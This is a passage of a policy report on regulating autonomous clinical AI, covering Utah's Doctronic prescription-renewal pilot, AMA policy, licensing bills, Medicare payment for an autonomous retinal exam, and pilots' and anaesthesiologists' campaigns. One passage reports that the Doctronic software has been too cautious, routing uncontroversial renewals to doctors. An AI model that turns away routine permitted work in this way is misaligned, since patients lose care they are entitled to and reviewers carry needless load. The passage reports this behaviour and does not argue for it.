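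The other published evidence is thin. Doctronic's own scientists compared its diagnoses with those of human doctors in 500 telehealth consultations and found that they matched in 80%. No independent reviewer checked the paper. The comparison also covered only diagnosis, whereas the pilot renews prescriptions, and a mismatch does not show whether the doctor or the software was right. Doctronic says it will publish peer-reviewed studies, and Utah has released some early data. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, says the software has so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial cases to doctors. His account is reassuring about how the software usually behaves, but it is little help in assessing the rare cases that the software should have sent to a doctor and did not.

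Bressman told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. That seems right for Phase Three but is harder to insist on for Phase One, because a trial in which a doctor approves every renewal is a fairly safe way to collect that data. The larger weakness is that Doctronic itself collects the data, which it reports to the state every month. Stanford Law School, in its summary, found no plans for an independent evaluation.

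The American College of Physicians wanted better evidence, and it also asked for "appropriate physician oversight" as a condition of autonomous renewal. If that means a doctor must review each case, no evidence could satisfy the college, because the renewal would no longer be autonomous. If it means doctors must monitor the system as a whole, Phase Three might qualify once the evidence is good enough.

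### The case for access

Supporters of the pilot argue that critics compare the software with a doctor whom many patients cannot reach, because appointments are scarce and cost money. A person with high blood pressure who cannot get an appointment before the pills run out may go without them. The board's letter focused on the danger of continuing a drug for too long, but the American College of Physicians acknowledges that interrupting treatment can also do serious harm. Without the software, the prescription may lapse, or a hurried doctor may approve the request after a glance. The software at least has to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies each time.

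*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reports a broader version of this argument from an article in the medical journal *JAMA*. The article treats the physician shortage and the rise of AI as one problem, because the supply of physicians is tightening as demand grows. Adam Oskowitz, cofounder of Doctronic, imagines software taking over tasks such as ordering tests and analysing results, which would let doctors manage thousands more patients.

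Utah's pilot can do only a small part of this. It helps people between appointments if they already have a prescription and still see a physician periodically, but not people who have no doctor.

People who argue for autonomous prescribing on grounds of access also have to show that removing the doctor's review would improve access much, since patients can already renew online in Phase One. If a physician can check a software-prepared renewal in one minute, they can check more than 400 in a working day. Removing the check would then save little physician time in a small pilot, though it could save much more if software renewed prescriptions for a whole country. Utah could settle this by publishing how long reviewers take and how long patients wait for them.

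Automatic renewal also has a drawback. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in, and may then discover an unrelated illness or offer a vaccination. They are also usually paid for the visit. Doctors therefore have both a medical and a financial reason to oppose automatic renewal, and their position on refills cannot show which matters more to them.

### Three resolutions at the AMA

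In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, had several proposals before it. One was a resolution by Roxanne Tyroch, a physician in the private-practice section, which cited Doctronic and a model bill for licensing AI. She wanted the AMA to write two model laws. The first would declare that AI may not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. The second would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

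The AMA's residents and fellows, doctors still in training, wanted nearly the opposite on licensing. Their resolution, in the AMA's *Report of Reference Committee* (2026), asked for an appropriate body to regulate and license autonomous clinical AI, and for that AI to work under direct physician supervision. An earlier draft had only opposed AI prescription services without such supervision, but the section's committee broadened the resolution because it expected AI to move well beyond prescriptions. Both groups wanted a doctor to stay in control, but the residents and fellows saw a licence as a way to enforce that control, while the other group saw it as a way for AI to escape it. The disagreement illustrates Larson's warning against treating a profession as a single actor.

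The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) lists both resolutions among three that the committee recommended replacing with a single substitute. On 9 June the delegates told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such tools would have to be part of a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician". They would also need auditable data on safety and efficacy. The delegates referred licensing for study and did not adopt the ban Tyroch had sought.

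Whether autonomous AI is allowed depends on what "direction" means. It might mean that a doctor must approve each prescription, which would rule out autonomous AI. Or it might include a standing instruction from a doctor, for example that software should renew a patient's blood-pressure pills for a year unless certain warning signs appear. Under that reading, a medical practice could run autonomous AI for its own patients, but a company that deals directly with the public could not. The AMA's press release supports the stricter reading, since it describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

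The debate included several kinds of objection. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, quotes Avani Patel's story of an AI program that diagnosed diabetes after mistaking a haemoglobin level of 11.2 for an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of 11.2. Patel heard the story from another delegate, and a single error doesn't show how often software or doctors make such mistakes, but a doctor who knew the patient would probably have noticed this one.

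Leanna Knight, a resident, spoke of the "huge sacrifices" that doctors make to be at a patient's bedside, which may be why doctors value their role but doesn't give patients a reason to prefer them. Her stronger argument was that hospitals and companies might use AI mostly in poor communities, so that vulnerable patients would get an algorithm while others still saw a physician. Whether this would be unjust depends partly on what care those patients have now. An algorithm might be better than no care, but it could also give a state an excuse to stop recruiting doctors for the places that lack them.

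The American Academy of Family Physicians preferred further study to a resolution. Its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, supported AI whose output physicians can verify. She also criticised the Utah pilot and said that refills for several conditions and for controlled substances were more than paperwork. The pilot, however, excludes controlled substances.

At the same meeting, the delegates renewed a policy against letting advanced practice nurses work without physicians in the health system for military veterans. These nurses hold licences, they can explain their decisions, and a board can discipline them. The AMA therefore cannot object that nobody would answer for their mistakes, yet its remedy for both nurses and software is a team led by a physician. The AMA may be right that physicians' longer training protects patients, but its policy defends physicians' control, which is a narrower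 aim than keeping human judgment in medicine.

### From tasks to responsibilities

In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes its claim that individual tasks will change while the physician's responsibilities remain "remarkably stable". Those responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and overseeing the responsible use of technology.

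A profession that claims authority over particular tasks, such as reading a scan or renewing a prescription, can lose them one at a time as software improves. A claim to judgment and human connection is much harder to disprove, but it gives regulators less guidance on which decisions need a doctor's signature.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, went further in his interview with Owens, doubting that simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. If he is right, the licensing laws would not stop a company from letting software perform and interpret such tests. Whyte may have meant only that a test is one part of a doctor's work. His example of what patients would reject was a language model treating chest pain in an emergency room, which is much harder than the renewals Utah has allowed.

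Two days before Owens's report, *JAMA* published an opinion article in which former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors took the opposite view. They argue that generative AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI that outperforms doctors to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and suggest that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. If they are right, the AMA's case for physician control would have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as accountability or what patients want.

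In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports four questions that should guide decisions on liability and licensing. The principle in the headline is more open than the June policy, because it implies that good enough evidence should at some point entitle AI to act.

### The FDA and H.R. 238

Under American law, the states usually regulate medical professionals and the federal government usually regulates medical technology. Software that prescribes belongs to both categories. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts told the Inquirer that Doctronic's software does. The executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

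Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still intervene, but under the current administration the agency has signalled that it prefers to leave such products alone. In July a spokesperson said the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot. A prescribing chatbot can therefore reach patients without the evidence the FDA may require of a device or the training a state requires of a doctor.

In August the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing medical devices with generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. This could suit a chatbot better than the usual device review, because a chatbot may meet any combination of illnesses and drugs, while a conventional device does one thing that a laboratory can test. Examiners already face that problem with medical students, and respond with broad examinations followed by years of supervised practice. But a company can replace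 its model overnight, whereas a person stays roughly the same after passing an examination, so any licence based on one would need a rule about when the software has to retake it. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI.

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law if the state authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. Tyroch's resolution listed the bill among the reasons for alarm. Yet the bill's conditions are stricter than Utah's approach, since they would exclude a chatbot that the FDA had not authorised.

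### Licences for AI companies

Several groups want the states to license AI directly. The most influential text is the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which would create a new kind of health-care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir, argues that developers must now either wait years for federal approval or release consumer apps unconnected to a patient's other care. It adds that developers cannot be reimbursed without a licence, so they charge patients cash or sell their software to existing providers as an assistant.

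ALEC, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, uses the same type of licence in its *Clinical AI Services Act*. The bill says regulation should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, likewise attributes most of the resistance to health workers' economic fears. Friedman made the same criticism of licensing, but the people now making it are also asking for a licence. AI companies have an economic interest in the outcome too, because a licence that brings reimbursement would be worth a lot to them.

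In November 2026 the AMA answered part of the question it had sent for study in June, with a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. Its press release distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. Unlike the October framework, the policy applies whatever the evidence shows. It may not block the Cicero and ALEC proposals, however, because they call for a different licence, held by a company, and do not ask a state to call software a physician.

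Refusing every kind of licence would not necessarily keep AI out of medicine. Doctronic launched in Utah without one, and Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. A licence would at least give a state something to revoke, and could require the company to report harm and hold insurance. According to Stanford Law School's summary, Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, which a licensing law could forbid. The AMA's residents seem to have seen this advantage of licensing. But while a doctor who loses a licence risks losing a career, the owners of a company that lost its licence might sell the software to another company that still had one.

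Doctors would also lose influence over who gets such a licence. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills, many of them based on Cicero's text. Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would place AI providers under a new "board of autonomous medical practice", separate from the board that licenses physicians. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 18 March. According to the site's summary, one seat on the new board would go to a member licensed to practise medicine.

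## How payment rules decide whether a machine may act alone

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, has paid for one kind of autonomous AI since 2021, although the Cicero Institute complains that AI developers cannot get reimbursement without a licence. Medicare pays the clinic that uses the software, and the clinic pays the developer. A clinic that loses money on each test will probably stop offering it, even if the FDA and the state allow the software to work alone.

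### From a code to a price

American doctors bill for most services with CPT codes, a set of billing codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) owns. An editorial panel convened by the AMA decides whether a new service gets a code and what the code covers. A second committee, the RUC, then surveys doctors about the time and effort the service takes and recommends a value to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS can accept the recommendation or set its own value. Private insurers negotiate their own rates, often starting from Medicare's.

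According to CMS (2021), each service has relative value units for the physician's work, for practice expense (staff, equipment and overheads) and for malpractice expense. CMS sets the price by adjusting the units for local costs and multiplying them by a fixed dollar amount, the conversion factor. For most doctors the factor was $33.40 in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2026 physician fee schedule*, so a service worth two units paid about $66.80 before the local adjustment.

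A test that software interprets alone involves no physician work, so nearly all of its value must come from practice expense. CMS counts staff time, supplies and equipment as direct costs of a service. But according to AAPC's *Radiology Coding Alert*, it treats most software and licensing fees as indirect costs tied to the hardware. CMS spreads indirect costs across services partly in proportion to their direct costs and physician work. A program that needs no doctor, little staff time and a fairly cheap camera therefore earns few units, even if the software fee is the clinic's largest expense.

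### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but many miss them. The autonomous system that the FDA authorised in 2018, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), screens for the disease in primary-care clinics. A staff member photographs both retinas. Without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

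Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. They compared its findings with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. Among the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%.

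The software therefore missed 25 people with the disease and referred 65 who did not need it. Those 25 would have been told to come back in a year, which is worse than what a careful specialist might have done for them but better than what many patients get if they never see a specialist. The trial did not measure whether the test prevented blindness, but it was much stronger evidence than Utah had when it let Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions. The researchers tested the software in the setting where clinics would use it and against a standard independent of its answers.

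The test got its own CPT code, 92229, in 2021. AAPC's *CPT® 92229, Under Ophthalmoscopy Procedures* describes the service as retinal imaging at the point of care with autonomous analysis and a report. Its price took longer to settle. Bruce Document Blog's *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026), an AI-written account based on CMS's rules that the blog marks as unverified, reports that the RUC recommended including a $25 fee for each analysis, which CMS refused to count as a direct cost. Commenters replied that without the analysis there was no service to bill for. CMS accepted that its method handled AI badly, but it kept the method and let the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set the price.

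The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reports that several Medicare contractors paid $54.51, the rate the academy had recommended, while the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower one. The academy warned that the lower rate could slow patients' access to the test and reduce payments to ophthalmologists who used it.

In 2022 CMS set a national price of about 1.36 units, or $45.69, by using the value of code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens. According to the blog, CMS acknowledged that the services were different but thought they cost a practice about the same. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software, called the decision "historic".

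Specialists do not always oppose machines that do their work. The ophthalmologists' academy wanted Medicare to pay more for a test that needs no ophthalmologist. One plausible reason is that the test gives more patients access to screening. Another is that it sends work to the academy's members, because Noridian, another Medicare contractor, states that a patient should be under an ophthalmologist's direct care once a test has found retinopathy. The software takes over the screening, which many patients were not getting, and leaves the treatment to the specialists.

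### What the clinic keeps

Corcoran Consulting Group's *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* lists a national Medicare rate of $46.76 for the automated exam. The rate is $30.39 when a physician interprets the photographs remotely and $18.70 when other staff review them. Medicare pays $16.37 more for the automated exam than for a physician's remote interpretation. The clinic does not keep all of that difference, because the software maker charges for its analysis.

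Suppose the maker charges $25 per exam, the fee that the RUC recommended, though actual contracts vary. The blog's figures for the other direct costs are 15 minutes of a technician's time at 50 cents a minute, and about 50 cents for a $14,000 camera that lasts five years. That camera cost assumes 28,000 exams in five years, or more than 20 every working day. Few primary-care clinics have enough patients with diabetes for that, so the second column assumes 200 exams a year.

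| Per exam, 2026 | Camera in heavy use | 200 exams a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare rate | $46.76 | $46.76 |
| Software fee | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| Technician | −$7.50 | −$7.50 |
| Camera | −$0.50 | −$14.00 |
| Left for the clinic | $13.76 | $0.26 |

The clinic must still pay for rent, billing and repeat photographs out of what is left. At 200 exams a year it roughly breaks even before those costs, and with fewer patients it loses money. A large practice can do fairly well, but a small rural clinic probably can't, even though its patients may live furthest from a specialist. Private insurers may pay more, and clinics may earn bonuses for screening more of their patients.

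The margin will probably shrink in 2027. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor for most doctors will fall to $32.63. If the exam keeps its current value of about 1.40 units, Medicare will pay $45.68 for it, a cent less than in 2022 even before adjusting for inflation. The clinic with 200 exams a year would then lose 82 cents on each.

AEYE Health, which sells a competing system, advertises that a clinic earns nothing from referring a patient elsewhere for an eye exam, whereas the automated exam brings in about $45 to $55 on average. Although this is a sales pitch, payment does give primary-care doctors a reason to accept autonomous AI for a task they did not previously do themselves.

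So far, few clinics seem to have responded. In a 2023 article in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found roughly 15,000 for code 92229, which still made it the second most used of the AI services they studied. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, so the test had reached only a tiny share of those who might need it. Use was concentrated in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals, which fits the arithmetic above. Use may have grown a lot since the count ended, two and a half years after the code took effect, but a code and a national price were not enough to make the test common quickly.

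### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

Since 2022, an appendix to CPT has sorted AI services into three categories by what the machine does. An assistive service detects something relevant, such as a possible nodule on a scan, without analysing it or drawing a conclusion. An augmentative service analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way, for example by calculating how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Both require a physician or another qualified professional to interpret the output and report on it. An autonomous service interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without the professional being involved at the time. CPT's "assistive" is narrower than the ordinary term "assistive AI", which covers the first two categories.

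The appendix divides autonomous services into three levels according to what happens after the machine reaches a conclusion. At the first level, the machine offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to carry it out. At the second, the machine starts the plan but alerts a physician, who can override it. At the third, the plan goes ahead unless a physician steps in to contest it. The eye exam seems to fit the first level, because someone still has to arrange the patient's treatment. Doctronic's renewals in Phase Three would come closer to the third.

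These distinctions affect physicians' income. If the description of a service requires a physician's interpretation, the RUC can recommend work units for it and the physician gets paid. Autonomous services get no work units. A developer that wants doctors to adopt its product might therefore prefer the augmentative category even if the doctor's interpretation adds little, in which case doctors would be paid for nominal review.

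In 2025 the panel also considered a separate section of CPT for algorithmic analyses. This section could make it easier to describe the software's work separately from a doctor's, but someone would still have to decide what it was worth.

### The radiologists' complaint

Radiologists mostly use AI that leaves the interpretation to them, and they object that Medicare does not pay them for checking its output. On 19 February 2026 the American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists, responded to the federal health department's request for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in medicine. It complained that Medicare usually folds the cost of AI into existing services, which "treats AI the same as commodity software". It said radiologists often spend extra time reviewing and validating AI output, so AI frequently adds to their work in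 the short term.

Suppose a radiologist receives the same fee for a chest scan whether the software flags nothing or six possible nodules. Each flag takes time to check, so the radiologist can earn more per hour by accepting or dismissing all six at a glance. A flat fee thus rewards careless review. Paying for the checking would remove some of that incentive, though a radiologist could collect the extra fee without looking properly.

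The college gives no timings for this extra work, so its letter doesn't show how large the burden is. The letter also says little about what should happen to fees if AI later makes reading faster. CMS has already proposed relying less on the RUC's surveys and reducing the value of services by 2.5% for 2026, on the assumption that doctors had become more efficient, according to the American Society of Retina Specialists' *Advocacy & Practice Updates*. If that assumption is wrong for radiologists who check AI output, they would be paid less even though their work has increased.

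The college would rather tie payment to measurable improvements in quality, efficiency or outcomes than have a separate CPT code for every AI tool. Separate codes for tools that read different scans and body parts would split the code set into too many pieces. Tying payment to improvements could mean paying for a tool that finds cancers earlier but not for one that only produces more flags. But a patient's outcome depends on many people besides the radiologist, and it may take years to see whether the cancers a tool helped to catch led to lives saved.

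Some of the letter's other requests would also strengthen the college's position. The college asks the government to encourage performance registries and perhaps accreditation for sites that use AI, and it already runs such a registry and is developing such a programme. It also wants the main users of clinical AI to be qualified for the service, meaning able to perform it without the AI. Under that condition, most primary-care clinics could not use the eye exam, which is useful there because their staff cannot diagnose retinopathy from a photograph.

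The college also notes that software makers sometimes take a disproportionate share of the technical fee, the part of the payment that covers equipment and staff. For the eye exam, for example, a $25 software fee is more than half of what Medicare pays.

### Medicare looks for another method

CMS now accepts that software needs different treatment. In July 2026 it proposed the term "Software as a Medical Service" for clinical software that analyses patient data, which excludes a hospital's billing and record-keeping programs. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal covered 36 codes in hospital outpatient departments, including automated retinal analysis. CMS would move 21 of these services into payment groups for new technology, at roughly their 2026 prices, while it worked out a lasting payment method.

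CMS also worried about per-click fees. If Medicare pays the hospital for each analysis and the hospital pays the maker for each one, the hospital and the maker can both gain from analyses that patients do not need. A flat subscription weakens the maker's incentive but leaves CMS with no obvious way to calculate the cost of one patient's test.

*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule in November, though officials were still asking the industry how to value some services. There is still no single route to payment. In August, CMS approved a temporary extra payment for hospital inpatients whose scans go through an Aidoc program, which sorts them by urgency but leaves radiologists to read them, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation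 Model* (2026). McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* notes that CMS also proposed using the physician fee schedule to pay for laboratory analyses that consist only of an algorithm, even though these may involve no physician.

A more radical change is to pay for patients' results instead of individual services. Medicare does this with digital health companies in a ten-year programme called ACCESS (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). A company might treat people with high blood pressure and receive its full payment only if enough of them reach a target. CMS's November roadmap for clinical AI would extend this approach. Bettelheim reports that the roadmap starts with lower-risk uses and allows more autonomy where the evidence supports it, under a standard of "better than today".

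Payment by results removes the bias against services that involve no physician work. It may create the opposite bias, because a company that receives the same sum either way keeps more if software replaces the doctor's time. State law would still limit what the software could do alone. Rare harms could also go undetected in the results that trigger payment, since average blood pressure can improve while a few patients suffer from a drug that a doctor would have stopped.

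### The AMA as critic and code owner

The AMA wants a physician to direct autonomous AI, yet it owns code 92229, which clinics use to bill for an eye exam that no physician interprets. The RUC, which the AMA convenes with the specialty societies, also recommended paying the software fee. Paying for the exam is consistent with the AMA's earlier support for paying for well-tested AI, since the exam had been tested in a proper trial. But a stricter reading of the AMA's June 2026 policy, under which a doctor must approve each result, would rule out the exam.

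Federal rules made CPT a national standard for electronic medical claims in 2000, so hospitals, insurers and software companies need a licence from the AMA to use it. The AMA's royalties, which come mostly from CPT, exceed $200 million a year and are several times what its members pay in dues. The AMA generally charges for use of the code set and takes no commission on each claim, so it earns nothing directly from an additional eye exam and has little reason to promote any particular AI product.

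The AMA has a financial interest in keeping CPT indispensable. If the panel refused to describe autonomous services, insurers and developers would look for codes elsewhere, and CMS can write its own. Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco (2026), in *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*, report that CMS asked in July for comments on reforming how CPT codes are written and valued. The Endocrine Society, in its *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, sees signs that CMS may move away from the AMA's process, because it proposed several codes of its own to replace CPT codes.

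The AMA and its members can therefore have different financial interests. A doctor who earns money by interpreting tests may want the panel to keep a physician's interpretation in every description. The association, as CPT's publisher, benefits financially if the codes keep covering medicine as it changes, including services performed without doctors. Anyone who attributes the AMA's opposition to unsupervised AI to income has to specify whether they mean the association's or its members'.

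Defenders of the arrangement reply that a code only describes a service and doesn't authorise anyone to perform it or oblige an insurer to pay for it. CMS also rejected the RUC's method for pricing the eye exam. The AMA's leadership doesn't vote on each code. The panel consists mostly of physicians, but insurers, hospitals, other health professions and CMS also nominate members.

The reply is right about permission and price, but the way a service is described still affects payment. A clinic has trouble billing for a service with no code, and whether the description includes "interpretation and report" determines whether there is any physician work to pay for. The panel, which the AMA's board appoints, also normally expects many physicians or other qualified professionals to be performing a service already before it gets a permanent code. Software meant to work without them would have difficulty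 meeting that requirement.

The panel approved a code for the eye exam, so it has not kept out all autonomous AI. But that was an easy case, because the exam mostly added screening that patients had been missing and sent new patients to specialists. Software that reads ordinary chest scans without a physician would be a harder case, because radiologists earn much of their income from interpreting scans.

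## Campaigns that kept a human in a core role

Payment rules can decide whether an automated service is worth offering once it is legal. Some groups have tried to stop automation earlier, by persuading a regulator or legislature to require a human in the role. Airline pilots in Europe, anaesthesiologists in the United States and therapists in Illinois have succeeded so far. An earlier generation of pilots lost a very similar campaign. Pilots need licences but bargain through unions and do not control entry to their work, so they are only partly a profession in the sense that doctors are.

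### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so some can sleep while two fly. Arab News' *Cathay working with Airbus on single-pilot system for long-haul flights* (2021) described Airbus's plan to certify its A350 for a single pilot during high-altitude cruise, the long middle part of a flight. Two pilots could then take turns resting, so the airline would not need a third or fourth.

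By February 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had ruled out allowing flights with only one pilot on board by 2030, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. But it was considering a proposal from Airbus and Dassault to let one pilot fly alone during cruise, which it might allow as early as 2027. Two pilots would still handle take-off and landing. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023) adds that the A350 would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that kept working in more situations than today's.

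Airbus presented flying with one pilot in the cockpit mainly as a way to reduce fatigue. It says in The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* that pilots could achieve "a better balance between working and resting time". In a joint statement, the American pilots' union ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA called the idea a "profit-driven scheme", according to Flying's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*.

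The unions told the public that no technology can replace a second pilot. IFALPA argued that no safeguard had yet matched having another capable, rested pilot in the cockpit (Fortune, 2022). In June 2023 the unions launched a joint campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", and the European association added the slogan "One Means None". SNPL's *Pilots from ECA take a stand against Single Pilot flights* describes demonstrations at French and Italian airports and a Dutch petition with almost 50,000 signatures.

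In the United States, where nobody had proposed to change the rule, the unions lobbied to keep the idea from spreading. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, reports that 175 pilots met members of Congress and 190 representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two pilots. Supporters of single-pilot cruise put forward no proposal at the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. ALPA's president credited the pilots' preparation. However, Francis writes for ALPA, and by then the supporters also faced an unfavourable safety study.

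### What the European study found

EASA had commissioned that study from a team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The team asked whether single-pilot cruise could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry, reviews of earlier research and two simulator experiments.

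One difficulty is noticing that the only pilot at the controls has fallen ill or asleep. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

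The resting pilot may also be little help at first. People think less clearly after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. A procedure could bar the woken pilot from decisions until the effect passed, but pilots in the simulator found this unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen could typically act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds, so the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within about 15 seconds.

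In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots flying alone in the fatigue experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment had few participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

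Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety for single-pilot cruise "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, and EASA notes that the study took the current cockpit as its reference. The study therefore could not test the aircraft that Airbus had in mind. The result still favoured the unions, because the manufacturers had to prove that their proposal was safe.

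The unions go further than the study. IFALPA doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough, and ALPA promises to oppose single-pilot cruise "in all forms, in all venues". If they mean this literally, no evidence about a better cockpit could change their position.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods under a practice called controlled rest, in which one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposed solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, with the resting pilot away from the controls. The current rules don't guarantee two alert pilots either. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had experienced microsleeps, lapses into sleep lasting seconds, in the cockpit within the previous four weeks, though tired pilots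 may have been more likely to respond. The unions want to reduce fatigue through stricter limits on working hours, which would help without removing a pilot but would require airlines to employ more of them.

### Who would have saved money

Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping these jobs, since a flight that now needs four pilots might need two. But they also share the danger with their passengers, which doctors and lawyers rarely do with their clients, so their concern for safety is more than an excuse to protect their jobs.

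The airlines' savings were less certain than either side implied. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working time. A two-pilot crew may work only limited hours, and a nap during cruise would not by itself extend them. To fly a fourteen-hour route with two pilots, an airline would need permission for both single-pilot cruise and a longer working day. Without the longer day, it would pay for new equipment and training and still need the extra pilots.

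In January 2025, before the study's final report, dated June, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA may have known the interim results, and it had also faced eighteen months of campaigning, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay.

EASA has since renamed its rule-making project after "smart cockpits", and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the project as on hold. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that Airbus's advanced automation projects may remain research for some years. On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it was joining the unions' campaign. The federation accepts AI that supports two pilots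 but not AI that replaces one.

EASA has left manufacturers a way to reopen the case for single-pilot cruise. They can introduce devices that monitor alertness or reduce workload while two pilots are still flying, and collect data on how well these work. If the devices prove reliable over several years, it will be harder to argue that nobody has shown single-pilot cruise to be safe.

### Anaesthesiologists and Sedasys

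Sedasys was a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the usual practice at the time was for a nurse to give older sedatives under the direction of the gastroenterologist performing the examination, or for an anaesthesia specialist to give propofol. Sedasys was meant to let the gastroenterologist and nurse give propofol without a specialist in the room.

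The team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated the first dose and delivered it over three minutes. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset to check that they could still respond. If the patient's oxygen level fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could reduce a dose by itself, but only a clinician could raise one.

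Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Sedasys, tested it in a trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. The researchers randomly assigned patients to Sedasys or the older sedatives, with a gastroenterologist and nurse in charge in both groups. The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels fell. Colonoscopy patients did better on this measure with Sedasys, and they recovered faster. But Sedasys also put more patients into deeper sedation than intended, the risk that worried anaesthesiologists most.

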